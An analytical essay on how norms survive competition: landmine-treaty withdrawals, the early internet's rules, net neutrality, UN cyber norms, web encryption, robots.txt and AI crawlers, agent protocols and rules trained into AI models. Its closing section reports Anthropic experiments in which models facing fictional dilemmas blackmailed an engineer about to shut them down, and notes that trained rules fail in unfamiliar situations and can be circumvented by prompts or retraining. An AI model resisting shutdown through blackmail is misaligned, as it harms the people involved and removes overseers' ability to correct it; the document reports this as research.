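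Older law still limits how states that leave the treaty may use mines. Lieber Institute's *Finland, Territorial Security, and Anti-personnel Mines* (2024) notes that Finland has other obligations on mines, including the protocol to the United Nations weapons convention. The protocol, revised in 1996, requires armies to put long-lasting anti-personnel mines inside marked and guarded areas. Finland now falls back on this weaker rule, which campaigners rejected in the 1990s.

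### What the casualty figures can show

Mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) says that new use, production and acquisition of mines contributed to the total. New use in Myanmar's civil war plausibly did, but the five withdrawals can't explain the rise, because three took effect four days before the end of the year and the other two in 2026.

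The rise came mostly from Syria. A United Nations report covered by YubaNet put the 2024 total at 1,945 killed and 4,325 injured, so the increase was about 650. Syria's count grew by more than half to 1,602, an increase of at least 530. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) attributes this to civilians returning to land full of old explosives after the Assad government fell. Myanmar had the most casualties of any country, with 1,891.

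Comparisons between years also need care. The count includes casualties from cluster bomb remnants and other unexploded weapons as well as mines, and Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Preliminary Global Casualty Data* (2026) warns that researchers revise the figures as new information arrives. Even a perfect count would lag far behind changes in the norm, because people step on mines that armies laid years or decades earlier. Any casualties the withdrawals cause may not appear in the figures until long after a future war.

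### What remains of the treaty

The treaty had 166 members in December 2025. Five have since left and Lebanon has joined, so it now has 162. That total rules out a sixth completed withdrawal, but a government that gave notice within the past six months would still be counted as a member.

The remaining members reacted mildly to the withdrawals. In its final report, the December 2025 meeting "noted with regret" that the five countries had decided to leave, called this a setback, and acknowledged that the five were exercising their national sovereignty. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that the text was too weak. No member appears to have proposed a penalty. Doing so would have been awkward, since leaving is legal and many members are military allies of the countries that left.

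The next annual meeting was due to run in Geneva from 30 November to 4 December 2026, under Zambia's presidency. On its opening day, the vice-president of the ICRC (2026) said in a statement that any use of anti-personnel mines, by anyone, must be condemned. The members' final text will be a small test of whether they are willing to do more than express regret now that some former members are preparing to produce the mines.

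The states leaving the treaty have not attacked the norm's purpose. When its withdrawal took effect, Finland said that it "remains committed to the humanitarian objectives" of the treaty and would keep supporting mine clearance (Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs, *Finland’s withdrawal from Ottawa Convention to take effect*). Finnemore and Sikkink would count such a justification as evidence that the norm still exists, but because Finland is buying mines, it is weak evidence that the norm still restrains Finland.

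### A reverse cascade, a regional exception or a norm that never bound

Five of 166 members is 3 per cent, but in Granovetter's model the share matters less than who leaves next. Exits by states whose own security has not changed would be the sign of a reverse cascade. There are traces of imitation inside the region. Estonia followed Finland's debate, and four governments made their recommendation together, which spared each from going first. There are no such traces outside the region so far. NPA's *Intersessional meetings of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* (2026) pointed out that Lebanon joined during a conflict on its own territory. Thailand and Cambodia have stayed in despite a violent border dispute in which mines injured Thai soldiers. But Poland left less than a year ago, and governments that decide slowly might not have acted yet.

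The exits look more like a regional response to a shared threat. All five countries that left border Russia. Norway does too, but it stayed and formally objected to Ukraine's suspension of the treaty. Its border with Russia is about 200 kilometres long, compared with more than 1,300 for Finland, so it may have less use for mines. It also hosted the 1997 talks that produced the treaty's text, so leaving would be more embarrassing. A threat from Russia therefore seems to have been necessary for leaving but not sufficient. The exits could still do harm outside the region, since any government that comes to fear its neighbour could give the same reason for leaving.

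Finland is strong evidence against a harsher interpretation, that the ban only ever bound states that had no need of mines. Downs and colleagues' argument about shallow agreements would suggest this interpretation, and it fits many of the members, as well as Russia, China and the United States, which stayed out. But Majamaa (2017), in *A Small Sacrifice for Security*, found that Finland joined despite an overwhelming belief that its defence depended on mines, because it thought its security also depended on a strong and cohesive international community. Finland then destroyed a million mines and did without them for a decade. The norm constrained Finland even though it wanted mines, but stopped doing so when Finland came to want them more.

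### Whether late joiners left first

States that join a norm late may be less committed to it, having joined because of pressure or because everyone else had. If so, they should be the first to go. The dates seem to bear this out, since all five leavers were among the last 40 of the 166 members to join. If five members had left at random, the chance of that would have been

(40/166) × (39/165) × (38/164) × (37/163) × (36/162) ≈ 0.0007,

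or about 1 in 1,500.

That figure is misleading because it treats the exits as five independent events, when the five governments faced the same threat and consulted one another. If the exits count as a single event, the chance is closer to 40 in 166, or about one in four, which is too high to count as evidence. Also, 35 of the last 40 countries to join have stayed. They include Greece and Türkiye, old rivals that joined on the same day in 2003 so that neither would give up mines alone.

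Among the states that left, those that joined the treaty earlier did not give notice later. Lithuania, the earliest to join, gave notice on the first day that any of them did, while Finland and Poland, the latest to join, gave notice last. Those gaps of a few weeks probably reflect parliamentary timetables more than commitment. Poland's place in the order also depends on whether joining is dated from signature or ratification, because it signed in December 1997 with the first wave of states but took fifteen years to ratify.

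States that joined late probably did so because they thought they still needed mines. Finland and Poland stayed out for years while they kept large stockpiles and worried about Russia, and that long-standing worry later led them to leave. An army's view of mines when its country joined would therefore be a better predictor of the next exit than the date of joining.

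## How the early internet's rules fared as money and state interests arrived

Most of the early internet's rules were habits and principles shared by a small community of researchers, so they had no formal exit procedure like the six months' notice Finland gave to leave the landmine ban. The rules weakened as newcomers who had never agreed to them became the majority. Rules for AI agents may weaken in the same way if companies that didn't help write them end up running most of the agents.

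### The founding rules

One early rule was that people should not use the network for business. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) paid for NSFNET, the long-distance "backbone" that linked university networks, and set an acceptable-use policy for it. Andrew Partan (1992) posted the text of a new version to a mailing list that February. The new version reserved the backbone for "open research and education" and ruled out most profit-making activity, including selling tickets for sports events. It allowed announcements of new products for researchers, "but not advertising of any kind". The policy covered only the backbone, and the NSF expected connecting networks to write their own policies.

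Users also expected courtesy from one another. On Usenet, a worldwide collection of discussion groups, this meant staying on a group's topic and not posting the same message to many groups. People who broke these rules got complaints and ridicule.

In *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984) explained an engineers' design rule, the end-to-end principle, with the example of sending a file from one computer to another. The network might lose or alter data, but so might a faulty disk, a memory error or a bug in the copying software, so even a perfect network would remove only one of these dangers. The receiving computer therefore has to read back the saved file and calculate a checksum, a short number derived from the contents, to compare with the original's. Once the computers at the two ends make this check, a guarantee from the network adds little.

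Programmers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology discovered by accident that their network checked data between gateways but not inside them. One faulty gateway swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes, which gradually corrupted the source files of an operating system. The files' owners had to correct them by hand from old listings.

The principle still allowed the network to help. If a network loses 1 per cent of packets, a file of 100 packets arrives complete with probability 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent, so sending the whole file takes 2.7 attempts on average. A file of 1,000 packets would take about 23,000. Having the network resend lost packets is clearly worthwhile, even though the ends must still check the result. According to a later Network Working Group memo, engineers over time also came to value the principle because it keeps the network open. When a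 network simply carries packets, anyone can launch a new application on it without asking permission.

The same engineers practised open publication. From 1969 they issued their technical standards as "Requests for Comments", which anyone could read, criticize and use.

Freedom from state control was more a demand than a shared rule, since governments never accepted it. Its best-known statement is *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace* (Barlow, 1996), which John Perry Barlow, a co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, wrote in protest against a new American law on indecent material online. He told governments, "You have no sovereignty where we gather", and predicted that their "guard posts" would soon fail. He also called cyberspace "an act of nature", although the American government had paid for its backbone until 1995.

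### Commerce and courtesy

The NSF loosened its own rule before businesses had overwhelmed it. Until mid-1990 the policy required traffic to support "scientific research and other scholarly activities", according to a report quoted in the mailing-list message *AUP revision to allow commercial traffic*. An interim version then widened the purpose to research and education, which made it easier for companies that sold information to academics to comply. Other companies built their own networks and connected them directly, so their traffic bypassed the backbone.

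In 1992 Congress let the NSF support networks that also carried a good deal of traffic unrelated to research and education. On 30 April 1995 the NSF retired its backbone service and commercial carriers took over, so its acceptable use policy no longer applied to any network. Finnemore and Hollis (2016), in *Constructing Norms for Global Cybersecurity*, observe that few people, if any, still question commercial use. Finnemore also helped develop the life cycle model, and commercial use is a good example of its last stage, internalization, although the norm people internalized was the opposite of the original one, which restricted commercial use.

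The courtesy rule failed more publicly. *Advertising on the Internet* (Karp, 1994), posted in February 1994 to a group about CD-ROMs, reproduced the NSF policy, apparently as a reminder to advertisers. On 12 April Laurence Canter and Martha Siegel, two immigration lawyers in Arizona, advertised their services in more than 5,000 Usenet groups. Furious users sent so many complaints that the lawyers' internet provider could not cope, and it closed their account. Canter and Siegel said the advertisement brought in about $100,000 of business, and they wrote a book telling others how to do the same.

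Shaming works best in small, closely connected groups, as Finnemore and Hollis point out, and a violator who doesn't value membership can ignore it. It also has little effect on an advertiser who needs only a tiny minority of recipients to buy. If sending a million messages costs $100, and one recipient in 100,000 buys something that earns the advertiser $50, the ten buyers bring in $500. The advertiser makes a profit even if everyone else is angry.

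People still disapprove of spam, but they no longer rely on disapproval to stop it. Volunteers wrote programs to delete mass postings, email companies built filters, and governments passed laws. The American law of 2003 permits unsolicited commercial email as long as the sender follows certain rules, so it is much weaker than the old norm against sending such email at all.

### Opposed interests

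*Tussle in Cyberspace* (Clark, Wroclawski and colleagues, 2002) offers a general explanation for these failures. David Clark had also helped write the end-to-end paper. The 2002 paper argues that the internet's creators and early users all wanted a network on which people could invent new applications, but that success brought in people with opposed aims. Music fans wanted to swap recordings and rights holders wanted to stop them, while governments wanted to tap conversations that users wanted to keep private. Internet providers had to connect to one another's networks while competing for the same customers. The paper calls this continuing struggle "tussle".

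A rule that depends on a common purpose does not protect against someone who gains by defeating another user. The end-to-end principle rested on the assumption that both ends wanted the packets to arrive, but the target of an attack does not want the attacker's packets. Organizations therefore installed firewalls, which block unapproved traffic. Engineers complained for over a decade that firewalls made it harder to introduce new applications, but most users preferred the protection. Moors's *A critical review of "End-to-end arguments in system design"* adds other challenges to the principle, including caches, which store copies of popular material inside the network.

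Clark and colleagues advised designers to leave room for such conflicts, warning that "Rigid designs will be broken". They also wanted to keep disputes in one area from affecting others. Domain names, for example, both identify machines and express trademarks, so trademark disputes disrupted the naming of machines.

Clark and colleagues' most useful example is a feature that engineers designed but that never became an open service across the internet. It let packets carry a request for better service, such as faster delivery. Providers would have had to pay for new equipment without knowing whether it would earn them anything, and customers had no way to direct their traffic to a provider that honoured the requests. Clark and colleagues offer this explanation only as a hypothesis, but it fits the failure well. Their theory is better at explaining why rules come under pressure than at predicting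 which ones will fail.

### Net neutrality

Clark and colleagues also feared that broadband would replace thousands of dial-up providers with just two, the customer's telephone company and cable company. These companies could favour their own services without losing many customers. Campaigners responded by trying to write the network's end-to-end openness into law. Under net neutrality, a term the legal scholar Tim Wu coined in 2003, internet providers may not block or slow lawful traffic or charge for priority. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American regulator, has repeatedly adopted such rules and lost them.

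| Date | Decision | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | FCC issues open-internet principles | Guidance of doubtful legal force |
| April 2010 | Court overturns an FCC order against Comcast for slowing file sharing | FCC needs a firmer legal basis |
| December 2010 | FCC adopts formal rules | First binding rules |
| January 2014 | Court strikes down most of them | Blocking and discrimination are legal again |
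| 2015 | FCC classes broadband as a telecommunications service | Stronger rules, which a court upholds in 2016 |
| December 2017 | FCC repeals the rules | A court mostly agrees in 2019, but leaves room for state laws |
| April 2024 | FCC restores the rules | A court suspends them before they take effect |
| January 2025 | Court rules that the FCC lacked the authority | No federal rules, though California's law remains |

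Democratic majorities at the FCC adopted the formal rules, and a Republican majority repealed them. The 2025 decision makes another reversal harder, because the court held that the FCC cannot treat broadband as a telecommunications service under existing law. Congress would probably have to pass a new law to restore the rules.

American providers did not block rival websites on a large scale after the 2017 repeal of federal net neutrality rules, although researchers at Northeastern University found mobile networks slowing video. Customers and large online companies would have objected to widespread blocking, several states had their own rules, and the FCC might have restored the federal ones. It is therefore hard to say how much of the remaining openness is due to a norm.

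### Borders and surveillance

Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu argued against Barlow's view in their 2006 book *Who Controls the Internet?* Their main example began in 2000, when a French court ordered Yahoo to stop people in France from viewing its auctions of Nazi memorabilia. Yahoo said this was impossible, but the court's experts estimated that the company could identify up to 90 per cent of French users, mostly from their network addresses. Yahoo also had assets in France that the court could seize, and the company soon removed the items.

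A government can put pressure on companies with staff, cables or money inside its borders, so it doesn't have to control every user. China went much further, requiring providers to filter foreign sites and police their own users. Determined users can get around such filters, but Goldsmith and Wu point out that a law can work without being perfectly enforced. In 1997 the Supreme Court, itself part of the state, struck down the main restrictions on indecent material in the American law that Barlow was protesting against.

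Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed that the American and British governments were collecting internet data on an enormous scale. Clark and colleagues had warned that "Peeking is irresistible" when packets carry readable information. In 2014, engineers declared mass monitoring an attack and promoted web encryption in response. Under a norm from a 2015 United Nations report, reproduced in UNIDIR (2019), states should respect the General Assembly's resolutions on privacy in the digital age. The states with the largest surveillance programmes accepted this norm but kept the programmes.

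### Rules for states

That report, by a UN Group of Governmental Experts (2015) with members from 20 countries, set out eleven voluntary norms for how states should behave online. Under these norms, for example, states should not damage one another's critical infrastructure, attack computer emergency teams, or knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful acts.

The infrastructure norm is weaker than it sounds. *The 2015 GGE Report*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, notes that each country decides for itself what counts as critical infrastructure. The norm also covers only activity "contrary to its obligations under international law" (quoted in ICT4Peace Foundation, *Critical Infrastructure and Offensive Cyber Operations*, 2019), so a state that thinks its operation is lawful can claim to be complying.

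On 23 December 2015 the General Assembly adopted a resolution endorsing the experts' work. The same day, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over that attack and over NotPetya, a destructive program that spread from Ukraine to companies and hospitals around the world in 2017. In February 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine, an attack on the satellite company Viasat disabled modems across Europe. Western governments blamed Russia for the Viasat attack too. Russia denies responsibility for such attacks.

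Other cases are less clear. The 2015 norms were meant for peacetime, so the laws of war may be a better test of the Viasat attack. In 2024 American agencies said that Chinese state hackers had gained hidden access to power, water and transport systems in the United States. China denied it. Such access may not breach the wording of the norm, because it prepares for damage but doesn't cause any. In 2019 The New York Times reported that the United States was placing code in Russia's power grid.

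Governments accused of cyberattacks usually deny responsibility, as they do with chemical weapons, and denial is easier online because attackers can disguise where they are. The United States has never formally admitted a role in Stuxnet, the program that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges. Finnemore and Hollis suggest that this is partly because it feared making such attacks seem normal when it was vulnerable to them itself.

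Finnemore and Hollis think governments focus too much on the wording of cyber norms. A text can set out who should do what, they argue, but a norm's promoters still have to get states to accept and expect that behaviour. Promoters can use incentives, persuasion and socialization, which includes shaming, training and regular contact.

A promise by China seemed at first to show that incentives worked. In 2014 the United States charged five Chinese officers with hacking American companies, and in September 2015, under threat of sanctions, China agreed not to steal commercial secrets online. Britain made a similar agreement the next month, and the G20 group of large economies endorsed the rule in November. Finnemore and Hollis thought a norm cascade might be under way. They considered that China might be insincere, but noted that an insincere promise can become real, as some Soviet promises on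 human rights did. In December 2018 the United States and Britain accused China of breaking its word. The speed with which the rule had spread was a poor guide to whether China would keep it once relations with the United States got worse.

In July 2025 a working group open to all UN members agreed to create a permanent forum, the Global Mechanism, to continue the talks. To reach agreement, negotiators cut material from the text. Digital Watch reports that they removed a voluntary checklist for putting the eleven norms into practice and dropped a planned group on international law, which disappointed African and Arab states. Global Partners Digital's *The OEWG ends and a new UN cybersecurity permanent mechanism is born* (2025) welcomed the agreement as a major achievement but questioned how much had been given up for consensus.

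The forum held its first full meeting in July 2026. UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* lists ransomware, attacks on infrastructure and AI among states' main concerns, but Kommersant reported an official view that the greatest danger was the use of technology to undermine states' sovereignty. Outside organizations had done much to lead the landmine talks, but some governments objected to letting certain ones take part in this forum. Khotcholava (2026), in *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices*, counts only 37 states that have published their views on how international law applies online, fewer than a fifth of UN members. Even so, Lopez Conte (2026), in *From Cyberspace to AI*, already draws on the cyber norms for lessons about military AI.

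### What survived, and why

| Founding rule | Who held it | Built into the technology? | Did it pay those able to break it? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-commercial use | NSF and academic networks | No | No | Disappeared from the general internet |
| Courtesy | Early users | No | No, for advertisers | Changed, with filters and laws doing most of the work |
| End-to-end principle | Network engineers | Yes | Partly | Changed, with many exceptions |
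| Open publication | Engineers | No | Yes, for most equipment makers | Survived for the core standards |
| Freedom from state control | Activists and some users | Partly | No | Disappeared as a general expectation |

Whether a rule was built into the technology explains some of these outcomes. BTW Media's *The acceptable use policy as an invisible allocation rule* points out that the NSF's limit was institutional rather than technical. A router would therefore carry a forbidden advertisement as readily as a research paper. Usenet's software likewise let two lawyers post to thousands of groups. The end-to-end principle shaped the internet's basic protocols, and much of it has survived, but people still made exceptions by adding firewalls, which didn't require replacing those protocols. Open publication survived even though no machine enforced it, so its survival needs a different explanation.

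Commercial usefulness fits all five rules better. A manufacturer that kept its protocols secret risked selling equipment that would not work with anyone else's, so open standards suited even fierce competitors. Openness is much less assured in applications such as messaging, where a company can gain by locking customers in, and many messaging services still don't connect to one another. This explanation is weakened by how easy it is to call a rule useful once it has survived. The service requests are a better test, because providers had the technical means but didn't expect to profit, and the feature failed.

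Luck also mattered, especially in which open system won. In early 1993 the University of Minnesota announced fees for some users of Gopher, then a popular way to browse documents online. That April CERN, the physics laboratory where the web began, made its web software free for anyone to use. Gopher faded while the web grew, and each new site made the web more attractive to the next user. Without CERN's decision, the dominant system might have been less open. But the decision helped the web spread partly because free software was useful to so many people, so we can't fully separate luck from usefulness here.

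## Rules built into technology compared with rules only declared

The early internet's ban on advertising was easy to break because it existed only as a written policy. A declaratory norm like this one exists as a pledge, statement or treaty text, and people have to choose to follow it. An embedded norm is built into a technical design, default, protocol or trained model, so people usually follow it just by using the technology. Embedded rules for AI might survive competition better than declared ones because breaking them takes work. Engineers have tried both approaches on the web, which provides some evidence.

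### How a design carries a rule

In his 1980 essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, the political theorist Langdon Winner argued that a design can settle a question that people would otherwise fight over in public. His best-known example was the low bridges over Long Island's parkways. Winner said Robert Moses, New York's chief road builder, made them low to keep out buses and the poor and Black passengers who relied on them. The sociologist Bernward Joerges later disputed the story, partly because the law already banned buses from those roads, but Winner's general argument doesn't depend on the story. He observed that people have the most freedom to choose when they first introduce a technology, and that their choices then become fixed in equipment, investment and habit.

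The legal scholars Joel Reidenberg and Lawrence Lessig applied similar ideas to computer networks. Reidenberg pointed out in 1998 that courts usually punish people after they break a rule, whereas software can stop them from breaking it. Lessig's 1999 book *Code* compared two university networks. Anyone at Chicago could plug in a computer and go online anonymously, while Harvard let only registered machines connect, so it could trace what people did. Harvard's rule worked even if students disagreed with it or didn't know about it.

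A rule built into technology starts as a designer's default, such as registration. Other people then write software and procedures that assume every machine has a known owner. Dropping the rule would mean changing those too, so it persists through path dependence. Eventually most users comply without making any decision, because the system offers no alternative. Their compliance looks like internalization, but it doesn't require them to believe in the rule, so it is poor evidence that they support it.

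Some technical rules block an act, as Harvard's network did with unregistered machines. Others only signal that an act is unwanted, like a "no entry" sign on an unlocked door. Such a signal is a declaratory norm, even if it has a precise technical format, because whoever receives it can ignore it. Many designs fall between the two and make an act slower, more expensive or easier to notice.

### How encryption became normal

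When a browser loads a page without encryption, anyone who carries the traffic can read or alter it. Most of the web still worked this way in May 2014, when the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, published *Pervasive Monitoring Is an Attack* (Farrell and Tschofenig, 2014). The document declared mass surveillance an attack on privacy, whatever its motive. Criminals and well-meaning governments would use the same techniques, so a protocol can't block one without blocking the other.

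The declaration required only that people writing new standards be able to explain, if asked, how they had considered surveillance. Farrell and Tschofenig acknowledged that the IETF did not control whether anyone used its standards. Some engineers disagreed with the declaration. In a blog post also called *Pervasive Monitoring is an Attack* (2014), the software developer Tim Bray described the resistance as "vociferous".

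Other organizations turned the declaration into a default. To use encryption, a website needs a certificate, a digital credential that lets browsers check they have reached the right site. Most owners had to buy one and install it by hand until late 2015, when the non-profit Let's Encrypt began issuing them free and automatically. The main browsers supported a faster version of the web's basic protocol only on encrypted connections. In 2017 Google's Chrome began to label unencrypted pages "not secure" if they had fields for passwords or card numbers, and in July 2018 it extended the label to all unencrypted pages. According to Let's Encrypt, using data from the Firefox browser, the encrypted share of page loads rose from about 58 per cent in mid-2017 to 81 per cent in early 2020.

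An invented example shows how the incentives changed. Suppose a small shop's website gets 100,000 visits a year, each worth 2 cents, and encryption costs $50 a year. The owner saves $50 by doing without it. If a browser warning drives away 5 per cent of visitors, the owner loses 5,000 × $0.02 = $100, so encryption is worth buying even if the owner has no opinion about surveillance. A free certificate also removes most of the $50 cost.

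The IETF's declaration may deserve only part of the credit for the spread of encryption. Google made encryption the default for Gmail in 2010, before the Snowden leaks. Browser makers also had commercial reasons to favour encryption, which stops internet providers from inserting advertisements or studying what customers read. This fits the pattern among the early internet's rules, which did best when they suited powerful companies.

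Web encryption has survived at least one direct challenge from a state. In July 2019 Kazakhstan's government told people to install a certificate that would let it read their encrypted traffic. Google, Mozilla and Apple made their browsers reject the certificate. But encryption protects data only in transit. It doesn't hide which servers a person contacts, and a government can still demand the data from the company at the other end. The IETF had promised only to make mass surveillance more expensive or easier to detect.

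### A request that crawlers could ignore

A crawler is a program that automatically visits web pages and copies them, for example to build a search index. Since the mid-1990s, website owners have used a text file called robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay out of some or all of a site. The file names particular crawlers, or addresses all of them, and lists the parts of the site they should avoid. Compliant crawlers read the file first, but nothing prevents a crawler from skipping it and copying the site anyway.

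Major search engines honoured these requests for decades, though no law required it. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) explains why this suited both sides. The file kept crawlers from overloading servers and identified traps such as endless calendar pages, and site owners had less reason to fight a company's crawlers if the company respected the file. Site owners also wanted the visitors that search engines sent them.

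AI companies wanted the same pages but sent fewer visitors in return. *terms.txt* (2026) cites a Pew Research Center study that recorded the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. People clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 per cent of visits when Google showed an AI summary, and in 15 per cent when it didn't. They clicked on a source named in the summary in only 1 per cent of the visits that showed one. Pew did not claim that the summaries caused the difference, since they may appear more often for questions that a short answer can settle.

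Website owners reacted quickly once AI companies named their crawlers. Longpre and colleagues used archived copies of 14,000 web domains, the sources of three large public collections of training text, to track each site's rules from 2016 to April 2024. They measured the share of tokens, the word fragments that language models process, that came from sites completely barring at least one of several AI developers and web archives. That share rose from about 1 per cent in mid-2023 to between 5 and 7 per cent in April 2024. On the largest and best-maintained sites, it rose from under 3 per cent to between 20 and 33 per cent in a year.

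These figures overstate the restrictions on any one company, because a site counted even if it barred only one crawler. In one sample of large sites, the share of tokens closed to OpenAI was 25.9 per cent, compared with 13.3 per cent for the AI company Anthropic and 4.1 per cent for Meta. Owners had to list each crawler by name, so a less famous company could escape a rule that the owner probably meant for everyone. A site's robots.txt file often conflicted with its terms of service. The rise in restrictions has since slowed, according to studies reviewed in *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026), and a small but growing number of sites invite AI crawlers.

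Researchers disagree about how well crawlers obey robots.txt. Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, changed the rules on their university's websites and watched 130 self-identified bots for 40 days. Bots complied less with stricter rules, and AI search crawlers rarely read the file at all. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) cites one study that found major AI crawlers generally respect robots.txt and another that found AI bots comply moderately, partly because impostors use their names. These results could all be true, since crawlers that gather training data may comply more than those that fetch pages to answer a user's question. Lower compliance with stricter rules is what one would expect from Downs and colleagues' argument about shallow agreements.

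### Better signals and real blocks

Since early 2025 an IETF group has been working on a clearer vocabulary for AI that website owners can use. By late 2026 its members had nearly agreed on what "AI training" means but still disagreed about the use of pages to answer questions after training. On 30 October 2026 Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic said they would support a simpler signal that lets owners refuse training by all crawlers at once. The signal comes from *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, a draft by Kevin Kelley of Anthropic that has no formal standing at the IETF. Cooper (2026), in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, expects that it may become the standard in practice anyway because the companies behind it are so large.

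With the new signal, websites no longer have to list every crawler, but it is still a request. OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* calls the company's support voluntary and says its practices will keep adapting. The signal has some outside backing in Europe, where companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI promise to respect such preferences. Its meaning also varies by company. Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, reports that at Google it will also cover some use of web pages in the Gemini model's answers.

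Other companies have tried to block crawlers outright. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for roughly a fifth of websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default on new customers' sites in July 2025. A year later, it gave all customers separate controls for search, agent and training bots, according to its *Your site, your rules* (2026). Sites that depend on advertising now refuse AI training by default, as Rijo reported in *Cloudflare blocks opaque AI crawlers from sites that disallow training* (2026).

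Google was the difficult case, because it gathers pages for search and for AI with the same crawler. Southern's *Cloudflare’s AI Crawler Rules Can Block Googlebot* (2026) warned that new defaults due on 15 September could cut off Google's crawler from sites that refused training. Few site owners could accept disappearing from Google. On that date, Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) instead announced an arrangement with Apple, Google and Microsoft that let sites refuse training and stay in search. For these companies, which mattered most, the technical block became a request in robots.txt again. According to Rijo's *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training* (2026), 17 per cent of Cloudflare's sites block AI training and under 1 per cent refuse search.

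A block also depends on identifying the crawler correctly. A crawler's operator chooses the name it sends, and can make one up or copy another crawler's. In August 2025 Cloudflare accused the AI search company Perplexity of disguising its crawlers as ordinary browsers, which Perplexity disputed. To make crawlers' names verifiable, engineers have proposed that crawlers sign each request with a secret cryptographic key. Websites could check the signature against a matching public key, and only the holder of the secret key could produce a valid signature.

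### Protocols and identifiers for AI agents

The same problem is more serious with AI agents, because they place orders and change files as well as read pages. Many of them reach other software through the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic released in November 2024. The protocol gives programs a common way to list the tools they offer, such as searching a calendar or sending an email, and lets an agent's software call them. OpenAI and Google adopted it within six months. Google also released a separate protocol, Agent2Agent, for communication between agents.

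The Model Context Protocol includes some rules that software can enforce and others that are only declared. Since March 2025 it has had a standard way for users to grant limited permission, so a calendar service can let an agent read appointments but reject any attempt to delete them. The protocol's 2025 documentation also recommended that a person always be able to refuse an agent's use of a tool. According to the same documentation, however, the protocol could not enforce its security principles, so this safeguard depends on whoever builds the agent's software.

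Many other rules of this kind are still undecided. *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (Flanagan, 2026) describes new groups forming almost weekly to work on matters such as how agents prove their identity, obtain permission and find one another. If Winner was right, the people in these groups have more freedom than those who later revise their work will have.

In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues suggested giving each running instance of an AI system, such as a particular chat session, an ID linked to information about it. They compared this to identifying a particular Boeing 747 as well as the type of aircraft. Someone dealing with an instance could check its safety certificates, and an investigator could find out whom to contact if it malfunctioned. They thought IDs would be most useful where a system could have a large effect, for example by moving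 money or contacting people.

Identifiers restrict what agents can do only if banks, shops and other services turn away agents without one, much as browsers put pressure on unencrypted sites by warning users about them. A bank has a good reason to do this if it bears the losses from fraud, but a shop that wants every sale may not. IDs meant to prevent misconduct could also let companies or governments track the people who use agents.

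### Rules trained into models

A developer can also train a rule into the model. Several companies publish documents, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, that describe how their models should behave. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) does this for Anthropic's Claude models, and the company uses it in training. On its own the document is a declaration, but if training works, the model will follow it in millions of conversations without anyone at the company deciding each case.

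Experiments can partly show how well this works. In *Teaching Claude Why*, a study done at Anthropic, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained copies of an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, on different material. They then measured how often each copy behaved badly in three tests based on fictional dilemmas, such as one where the model could blackmail an engineer who was about to shut it down.

| Training material | Amount (tokens) | Rate of bad behaviour |
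|---|---|---|
| None of the material below | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar examples that also give ethical reasons | 30 million | 3% |
| More examples with reasons | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on examples of good conduct did little until the examples included the reasons for it. The advice data contained only conversations in which a person had the dilemma, but training on it still changed what the model did when it faced the choice itself, and improved its behaviour on a separate, broader audit. Training on close copies of the tests mostly improved behaviour on those tests alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it behaved badly in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models did.

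Anthropic also trained models on documents about the constitution and on invented stories about AI systems acting well. In one experiment this reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not about blackmail. The improvement lasted through later training that rewards a model for good results. Kutasov and colleagues warn that their tests cover a limited set of failures, that they worked mainly with small and medium-sized models, and that they don't fully understand why the methods work.

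Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), also at Anthropic, gave a less hopeful assessment in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the experiments, which also found that the most obvious kind of training generalized badly, but it suggests that the successes in *Teaching Claude Why* are not yet typical. Anthropic has an interest in the method's success, so the admission that it often falls short carries some weight.

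A trained rule is therefore weaker than a block, because training only changes how likely a model is to make a forbidden request, while a working permission check rejects every one. If the 1 per cent rate held in a million comparable situations, the model would misbehave 10,000 times. A trained rule is also harder to inspect. Anyone can read the constitution, but the text doesn't show what the model has learned, and Lindsey reports that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

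### Who can change the design

An embedded rule binds only people who can't alter the design, and for each of these rules somebody can.

| Rule | How someone breaks it | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Robots.txt request | Ignore it | Each site owner |
| Web encryption | Accept warnings and lost visitors | Browser makers |
| Limit on an agent's access to a tool | Find a flaw or steal a credential | The service that runs the tool |
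| Rule trained into a company's hosted model | Find a prompt or situation where training fails | The company |
| Rule trained into a model with open weights | Retrain the model | Anyone with a copy |

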